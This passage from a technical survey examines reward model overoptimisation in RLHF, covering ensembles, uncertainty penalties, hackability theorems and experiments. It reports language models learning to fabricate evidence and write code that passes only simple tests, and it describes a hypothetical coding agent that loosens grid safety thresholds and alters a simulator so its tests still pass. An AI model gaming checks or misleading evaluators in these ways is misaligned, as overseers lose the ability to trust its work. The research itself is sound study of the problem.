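If an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons gives a response very different scores, the comparisons probably don't determine its reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five proxy reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the new linear head's starting weights and the order of the data. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

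They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did with noisy labels, since one badly wrong model can still pull the average up.

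Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. In this experiment, then, the cautious rules preserved gains that relying on the KL penalty alone would have lost.

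The worked example shows why this can work. If two reward models kept different starting weights on confidence and learned a + 0.5c and a − 0.3c, their minimum falls as c moves away from zero in either direction, so the policy has no reason to change confidence. But if people do prefer more confident answers, the ensemble also gives up that gain.

Disagreement is less useful for the other two kinds of missing direction. If accuracy and confidence vary only together, models that start near zero all converge to roughly 0.8a + 0.4c, so they share the false weight. If two responses have identical features, every linear head on those features gives them equal scores, so the ensemble shows no disagreement about which is better. More generally, suppose each model's error is b + eᵢ, where b is common to all models. Averaging reduces the effect of the individual errors eᵢ, but b cancels out of every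 difference between models, so no measure of disagreement can reveal it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies, showing that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors when the labels came from humans. They built ensembles of five T5 reward models that differed in pretraining or fine-tuning seed, and used a larger reward model and a separate language model as judges. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single models, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, presumably because pretraining affects which features a model has. But the policies still learned to write summaries that were too short when the reward was factual accuracy, and too long when it was general quality. Assistants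 trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one case the whole ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

Coste and colleagues report a more optimistic result, perhaps partly because they took their labels from a gold model. Their experiment therefore counts any bias in that model as correct.

### Uncertainty from the training data

Ensembles require several reward models in memory and detect gaps only indirectly. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the final-layer features of a single reward model. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), AdvPO computes a matrix M from the features of the reward model's training data, uses M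 to define a region of plausible rewards, and optimises the policy against a pessimistic reward from that region. This is close to the pessimistic score of Zhu and colleagues. A policy that changes the average features by s receives a penalty of f·√(sᵀM⁻¹s), where f sets the degree of caution.

Such a penalty can detect a feature that never varies within a pair. Suppose 10,000 pairs typically differ by 1.41 in accuracy and never in confidence, and M is the sum of d·dᵀ over the pairs plus 1 on the diagonal. A change in confidence then has about 140 times the uncertainty of an equal change in accuracy. With f = 1, the penalty for changing confidence outweighs the 0.5 points per unit that the learned reward gives for it, so the policy hardly changes it. As with an ensemble, any real benefit from confidence is lost. Unlike an ensemble, this method doesn't need several models with different starting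 weights, so it still works if every weight on confidence starts at zero.

When accuracy and confidence vary only together in the comparison pairs, the uncertainty penalty detects changes that separate them, such as raising confidence alone, because the pairs barely cover those directions. But a policy can also raise both in the usual proportion, as the learned reward 0.8a + 0.4c encourages. The data support the predicted gain from that change, except that the reward model has no feature for the true reward's penalty on c². The c² term is still missing when annotators compare randomly drawn responses, and because those responses cover confidence well, M gives no warning when the policy becomes extremely confident.

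### How easily an update could change sign

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which developers often don't have when they use someone else's model. Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, needs only the weights of the linear head and the policy's current responses.

It builds on a form of reinforcement learning called Dr.GRPO, which samples a group of K responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that changes the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. Let hⱼ be the features of response j and h̄ the group's average features. With a linear head w, the advantage is

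Aⱼ = w·(hⱼ − h̄)

If the correct weights were w + δ, the advantage would change by δ·(hⱼ − h̄). For an error of a given length ‖δ‖, the largest possible change is ‖δ‖·‖hⱼ − h̄‖, when δ points along hⱼ − h̄. The smallest error that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius, Δⱼ. They multiply each advantage by 1 − e/Δⱼ, where e is the size of error they want to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one is at distance 2 from the group's average features and the other at distance 20. Their radii are 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/20 = 0.05. With e = 0.1, the first keeps 80% of its advantage, while the second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely even though it scored above average. In practice, they choose e in each batch so that a fixed fraction of responses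 have the sign of their advantage reversed.

They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for learning from feedback. They used a gold model to measure how often the policy's response was better than the reference response. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The ensemble in the comparison had three members and used the variance penalty. Another method, BSPO, changes the reward model's training objective.

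| Gold win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
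| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The improvement was clearest for Pythia 1B and for the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm, where ordinary optimisation made the policy worse than before. With the larger models, its lead over AdvPO was only one to three points. The exception was summarisation with Qwen 1.5B, where BSPO did much better and ordinary optimisation did as well as SignCert-PO. The ensemble did worse than ordinary optimisation on all four summary tests. This contrasts with the results of Coste and colleagues, but the ensemble's members were smaller here to keep the total size comparable.

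Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which developers without a gold model couldn't do, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's advantage was greatest with the smallest preference dataset, about 116,000 pairs, and shrank as the data grew.

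It is less clear what the radius measures. The formula simplifies to ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and hⱼ − h̄, so it depends on the direction in which a response differs from the group but not on how far. With the learned reward a + 0.5c, a response that is unusual only in accuracy has a radius of 1, and one that is unusual only in confidence has a radius of 0.5. SignCert-PO would therefore discount confidence more, which is right in this case, but only because the weight on confidence is small, regardless of what the comparisons contained. If that weight had started at 2, the method would discount accuracy more.

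The radius therefore can't reliably detect a feature that never varied within a pair. For features that varied only together, the radius is largest for responses that differ along the learned combination 0.8a + 0.4c, so it discounts that combination least. Two responses with identical features have the same radius, even if people prefer one of them. The method may also suppress an unusually good answer if its features are far from the group's average and its advantage is modest.

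An appendix to the paper describes a version that replaces the distance ‖hⱼ − h̄‖ with the standard deviation of the advantage, given the training comparisons. With 10,000 randomly drawn pairs matched for confidence and a weak prior on the weights (precision 1), an advantage of 1 from accuracy would be about 45 standard deviations from zero, while an advantage of 0.5 from confidence would be half a standard deviation from zero. This version would detect the gap in the data, but it needs the same training data as AdvPO.

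Some evidence suggests that the simpler radius is still useful. Across responses, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole reward model. Signs with a larger radius also agreed more often with the gold model. This agreement is more direct evidence about whether the reward is right than the correlation, which concerns sensitivity to changes in the weights.

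### The worst reward that correlates with the proxy

All methods that estimate uncertainty from a reward model's features miss errors those features can't express. An alternative is to assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take this assumption from Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), whose method, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of a chi-squared divergence. The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead find the policy that does best under the worst reward with the assumed correlation.

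The worst case has a fairly simple formula. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let m be the average proxy reward under the new policy and D the mean square of π/π₀ − 1 under the reference policy, which equals C − 1. Of this squared change, m² lies along the proxy, and the remainder can count fully against the rest. The guaranteed gain is therefore

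ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D − m²)

Holding optimisation back in this way protects against all three kinds of missing direction without detecting any of them, because the set of possible rewards includes ones that depend on features the reward model lacks. It can also give up much of the available gain. In the worked example, the correlation between a + 0.5c and a − c² is 0.52. Among the exponentially tilted policies, the guaranteed gain is highest at t = 0.36, after 0.08 nats, and becomes negative at about t = 0.7. The actual gain at t = 0.36 is 0.33, a third of the gain available at t = 2.

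The method also needs a value for the correlation ρ, which nobody can measure without access to the true reward. Setting ρ too high invalidates the guarantee, and setting it too low gives up more of the gain. Liu, Sun and Zheng's second version gives up less of the gain by assuming that the true reward is linear in known features. The assumption rules out many of the worst cases, but it removes the protection against features that the reward model lacks. Both versions had better worst-case results than ORPO in five simulated environments.

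The correlation also gives no information about behaviour that the reference policy never produces, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low, so the guarantee applies only to policies that never produce such behaviour either. A language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, so few responses are strictly excluded, but shifting much probability to a very rare one makes D enormous. The method will therefore reject a new kind of answer that the reference policy almost never gives, even if people would prefer it.

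## The view that some failures survive any amount of comparison data

Collecting better data and restraining optimisation both work best when the labels reflect what people want and the reward model can represent it. If either leaves out something people value, more comparisons of the same kind will not supply it. In the worked example, the reward model lacks a c² feature. Labels can also be wrong. Suppose confident answers impress annotators, who choose according to a + 0.5c although the true reward is a − c². Varying confidence within the pairs removed the false weight of 0.5 when the labels were right, but with these labels it would reproduce that weight, and more precisely as the data grew. A penalty based on uncertainty would shrink as data was added, so it would not reveal the error.

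*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the general problem as compression. A reward model reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compares AI designers to people drafting contracts, who also must turn broad intentions into terms that others can apply.

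### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Omitting something people value from a proxy does harm mainly because optimisation can reduce it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case where this happens. People's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes draw on the same limited resources, which constrains how high they can all be at once. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. As long as an ignored attribute is above its minimum, lowering it frees resources that can raise the proxy. An optimiser that converges therefore drives every ignored attribute to its minimum.

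Their example is a system that recommends online content and affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each, and optimisation raises them equally while taking resources equally from diversity and well-being:

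| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, an extra point of revenue costs about half a point of diversity. When revenue reaches 7, it costs 7 points.

The loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot usefully fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level must be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. This is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must have a low enough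 minimum. Optimising any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it includes then eventually pushes utility below the chosen level.

A smaller example shows why the minimum matters. Let utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with x + y at most 0, and let the proxy be x alone. If optimisation starts at x = −1 and y = 1, utility rises from −3.1 to a peak of −2 at x = 0. It then falls as x increases and y decreases, ending at −3.1 if the minimum of y is −1 and at −20.1 if it is −3.

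The theorem requires the proxy to increase with every attribute it includes, but a learned reward may not. If annotators compared states along the path in the table, even a reward model whose only inputs were revenue and quality could learn to score a revenue of 5 above a revenue of 7, because the labels would reflect the lost diversity. This requires labels for states with a revenue of 7, which a dataset collected before optimisation may lack. It also works only if a given increase in revenue always reduces diversity by the same amount.

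Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to hold the ignored attributes at their starting values, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the table's example, this prevents the loss but allows no gain, because 3 and 3 is already the best use of the remaining resources. Designers would also have to protect many attributes that they have not listed.

The other remedy is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately, since the system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers ignored attributes only as far as the proxy benefits. Utility then keeps rising if people update the proxy often enough and always include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit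 of resources. In the table, those attributes are revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, when people should stop. The two remedies together lead to the best possible state, but people must be able to see what is happening to the attributes the proxy ignores.

### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out which proxies can never mislead an optimiser. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher on it is never worse overall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone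 above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, as language models do when they sample responses. A robot that cleans only the attic half of the time, and nothing otherwise, earns 0.5 under both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that all the probabilities can change slightly in any direction, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them treats every policy as equally good.

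For a single prompt with a finite number of possible responses, the proof is short. A policy's average reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y), which is linear in the probabilities. Subtracting a constant from every reward changes no ranking, so we can make both rewards average zero across the possible responses. Call the resulting vectors P for the proxy and R for the true reward, and let θ be the angle between them. Changing the probabilities by a small multiple of

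v = P/|P| − R/|R|

raises the average proxy reward in proportion to |P|(1 − cos θ) and lowers the average true reward in proportion to |R|(1 − cos θ). The only escape is θ = 0, where the true reward is a positive multiple of the proxy plus a constant.

Considering only policies that are close to optimal, nearly deterministic, or within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy does not help, because these sets also contain open sets. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, provided the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a small correction.

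*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the result to agents that have the right reward but plan with an imperfect model of their environment. A policy's value is not linear in such a model, so the proof compares gradients instead. If the gradients of the true and predicted values point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one value and lower the other. If the gradients point the same way everywhere, the two values rank all policies identically. A perfect reward would therefore not guarantee safety for an agent with imperfect predictions.

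The paper then relaxes the definition to count only reversals in which both values differ by more than a tolerance ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, ε is 1, and the predicted transition probabilities are off by at most 1% (in total variation distance). Then no such reversal can occur if the agent's effective planning horizon is 11 steps or less. With an error of at most 0.01%, this limit rises to 101 steps.

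### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could fix either problem once they knew about it, but there are too many possible problems to list in advance.

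Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's preferences the reward must contain to keep average performance above a safety threshold V:

bits ≥ KL(V ‖ q) / p

Here q is roughly the performance of an agent that maximises an arbitrary reward, and the KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and q. The denominator p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over possible environments. The formula divides by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so designers need to describe about 1/p of them.

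With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.3 bits. Each comparison label carries at most one bit, so designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if it is one in a billion. Collecting 2.3 million comparisons would be a large but feasible task. Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be too large to collect, because specifying even one outcome for a long-running agent might take terabytes. The bound would be that large only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

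The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a serious limitation, because reward models are meant to generalise. In a second version, outcomes fall into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would hardly change, because an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can probably reach the others. If each group instead contained 1,000 outcomes that could be attained independently, the bound would be about 1,000 times lower. The result is therefore more worrying for agents that act over long periods in varied environments than for a chatbot whose reward model generalises well across answers.

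### Errors that annotators do not notice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimisation makes errors harder for people to detect. One language model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. For 250 questions per dataset, they judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which model had produced them.

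| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before → after | Change in approval of wrong outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed simple tests but failed others.

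Wen and colleagues used no learned reward model for programming. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Evaluators' approval correlated at 0.59 with this reward, but only at 0.49 with passing the full set of tests. A reward model trained on these evaluators' labels would therefore probably learn something closer to the simple tests than to correctness, and more labels from them wouldn't change that.

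The question-answering results are more ambiguous. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, but the arguments they judged came from humans and GPT-4, so the policy may have exploited the reward model's poor coverage of the policy's own arguments. Better data could fix that. People could also have detected the errors in principle, since the correct answers came from people who had as much time as they wanted. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on hurried annotators, but weaker evidence that some failures can't be corrected by any human feedback.

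### Annotators who disagree

Even careful annotators can produce a flawed reward model if they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms those who need it.

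Income here is hidden context, meaning something that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response, and this can rank responses differently from their average value to users.

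Suppose 80% of users gain 0.1 points when the chatbot leaves out the grant, while the other 20% lose 5 points. Users then lose 0.92 points on average. But if everyone reliably chooses the response they prefer, 80% of labels favour leaving the grant out, and the learned reward for that response is 1.39 higher. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of that 80% more accurate.

This result depends on how consistently people choose. If each user's choices instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, the high-income users would choose almost at random, and only 42% of labels would favour leaving out the grant. Noise in the labels would then indicate how strongly people feel, as in the theorem about identifying rewards from comparisons.

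As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The range was wide where the two goals conflicted, and penalising responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method can detect disagreement, but developers still have to decide whose preferences should count for more. The penalty would not necessarily help the low-income students, because users also disagree on the response about the grant.

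### Criteria missing from written rubrics

Some developers now replace the single score of a reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the reward easier to inspect and lets researchers separate errors in applying the criteria from gaps in the criteria themselves, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

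Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models served as reference judges. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

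Even with the strong verifier, training produced medical answers that the reference judges usually preferred only when they used the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

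The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with a reader's limited attention as the shared resource.

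Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding criteria against false or irrelevant content would prevent the decline, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational. They trained only one model per configuration, and the judges without a rubric were language models that may have their own biases about length. Still, the decline is hard to attribute to the verifier, because the same judges reversed their preference when they stopped using the rubric.

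### Which premises the replies deny

One reply is that a worst-case theorem can show that a bad policy with a higher proxy reward exists without showing that optimisation will reach one. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that gives the best response 85% of the time and the worst 15% of the time has a higher proxy reward than one that always gives the middle response, but a lower true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. But maximising the proxy still leads to the best response every time.

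*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which introduced the correlation assumption behind ORPO, uses a less strict definition, calling a correlated proxy hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The three-response proxy is safe by this standard, but the learned reward a + 0.5c in the worked example is hackable because fully optimising it lowers the true reward without limit. This reply therefore weakens the general theorems considerably, but it does not rule out serious failures. It also doesn't apply to the results from Wen and Mahmoud and their colleagues, which came from trained language models.

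Another reply is that the reward need not stay fixed. People can watch what the policy does and change the labels, the criteria or the reward model. Marklund and colleagues call this a promising way around their theorem, but leave open when it would work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward repaired by its method is not hackable in the sense that Laidlaw and colleagues define. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit but cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote.

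Revision helps only if it brings in the missing information. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges noticed the decline as soon as they stopped using the rubric, so revising the rubric seems promising. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, evaluators approved 65% to 70% of wrong answers after training, so new labels from them would often reward the same errors. The evaluators would need more time or better tools. In the college example, another round of feedback from the same mix of users would change nothing unless developers also recorded users' circumstances or gave their interests more weight.

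One could also accept that the reward is incomplete but deny that optimisation must go far enough for this to matter. In the recommender example, people end up better off than they started if optimisation stops at any point before the proxy reaches 12.8. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information designers can provide, some combination of proxy and KL-limited optimisation strength improves on the best uninformed policy, as long as the policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in true value. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength for the proxy that developers actually have.

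Mahmoud and colleagues tested a possible signal for when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Measuring this gap requires no outside judge, and its changes during training correlated at 0.91 or higher with the reference judges' rubric scores. With the weak verifier, it correctly indicated that training should stop early. But the signal depends on the same rubric as the reward, so it cannot detect harm from a missing criterion. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the signal kept improving until near the end of training, by which time judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

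## Does better coverage reduce overoptimisation? The experiments

Attempts to reduce overoptimisation with better data usually change several things at once. Suppose developers partly train a policy, have annotators compare its latest answers, and add these comparisons to the old ones. The reward model then has more labels, and the new labels are for different answers and were collected after the policy had changed. In the error bound of Zhu and colleagues, the number of comparisons and the coverage coefficient are separate factors, and quadrupling the first improves the bound as much as halving the second. An experiment that changes both therefore can't show that coverage made the difference.

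### More comparisons of the same kind

Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose with the number of comparisons, but they had no formula for the increase. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Annotators compare M pairs, and the policy may then move K nats away from a starting policy that contains no information about the rewards. Its average gain in true reward is at most

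σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the usual square-root gain for normal rewards. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The rewards are independent, so the labels provide no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those roughly 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N).

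For example, if p is 1% and annotators make 10,000 comparisons, the gain is at most 3.26σ, and moving further than 5.3 nats cannot raise that limit. With a million comparisons the limit is 4.45σ, so 100 times as much data raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of pairs, the gain comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large, even with Bradley–Terry noise in the labels.

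The bound describes where the gain in true reward stops growing, but it doesn't predict a fall. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the labels, so a policy that raises the proxy by one point also raises the true reward by one point on average. The theory leaves out the errors that optimisation can exploit in a trained reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. On 128 other prompts, they ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached.

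For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted badly. Statistical tests could not separate √(log M) from log M for this proxy, but they favoured √(log M) for the two larger ones. When Bradley–Terry noise reversed a third of the labels, both forms still fitted the smallest proxy's peaks with an R² of about 0.95. The gold rewards for individual prompts were often visibly skewed, so the law seems to hold somewhat beyond its assumptions.

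If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it means raising M to the fourth power. Someone with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion, and the KL budget would also have to quadruple. If the gain is proportional to log M, squaring M is enough, so they would need only a million. The results for the smallest proxy are compatible with both laws, even though the number of comparisons needed to double the gain differs by a factor of a million in this example. The fitted constant a also changes the number needed from any particular starting point. The two laws have similar implications for ordinary data collection, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 3.7% and log M by 7.5%.

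It is less clear that the number of comparisons caused the improvement. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The wider variety of prompts might explain much of the gain. Larger datasets also meant longer training. They trained each proxy for one pass through its data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Gao and colleagues had ruled out a similar problem in their own experiment.

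A higher peak also doesn't necessarily mean less overoptimisation, because how far true reward falls beyond the peak can't be inferred from its height. Finding the peak also requires gold rewards, which developers don't have. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy either. They used best-of-n and simulated an exponential tilt by reweighting the same 8,192 answers. All the training answers came from the reference policy, so the experiment tested the effect of more data, but not whether comparisons of other answers would have helped more.

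### Choosing which responses to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, kept the number of expert labels fixed and changed which responses received them. In their setup, an inexpensive judge, such as a language model with a scoring rubric, gives each response a score j. Experts supply the true reward h for a few responses. Developers use these labels to correct j, giving a new score r, then optimise the policy against r.

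Let t = 1/β be the strength of the optimisation, as in the worked example. Optimising against r gives the exponential tilt π_r, while optimising against the true reward would give π_h. Dandapanthula and colleagues define the regret as how far π_r falls below π_h in average true reward minus the KL penalty. This regret equals KL(π_r ‖ π_h)/t.

To bound the regret, change the reward gradually from r to h and consider the optimal policy at each point along the way. The KL divergence between π_r and π_h is at most t²/2 times the largest variance of h − r under any of these policies. (Variance is the right measure because adding a constant to every score changes no policy.) Now let ρ be the distribution from which developers draw the responses to label, and suppose that none of the policies makes any response more than C times as likely as ρ does. The variance under those policies is then at most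 C times the variance under ρ, so

regret ≤ (t/2) · C · Var_ρ(h − r)

Var_ρ(h − r) is the error that remains on responses like the labelled ones, and C measures coverage. Labelling the original model's typical responses can make that error small, but C stays large if optimisation favours responses that the original model rarely gives.

Developers can't compute C in advance because it depends on h. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that h and r both lie in a known set of rewards around j. For each response, they find the highest probability that any policy optimised for a reward in this set would give it. They divide these maximum probabilities by their sum, Z, to get a distribution called the envelope. If ρ is the envelope, C is at most Z. The envelope is the safest choice when developers know only the set, because any other distribution makes some response less likely than the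 envelope does, so its worst-case C exceeds Z.

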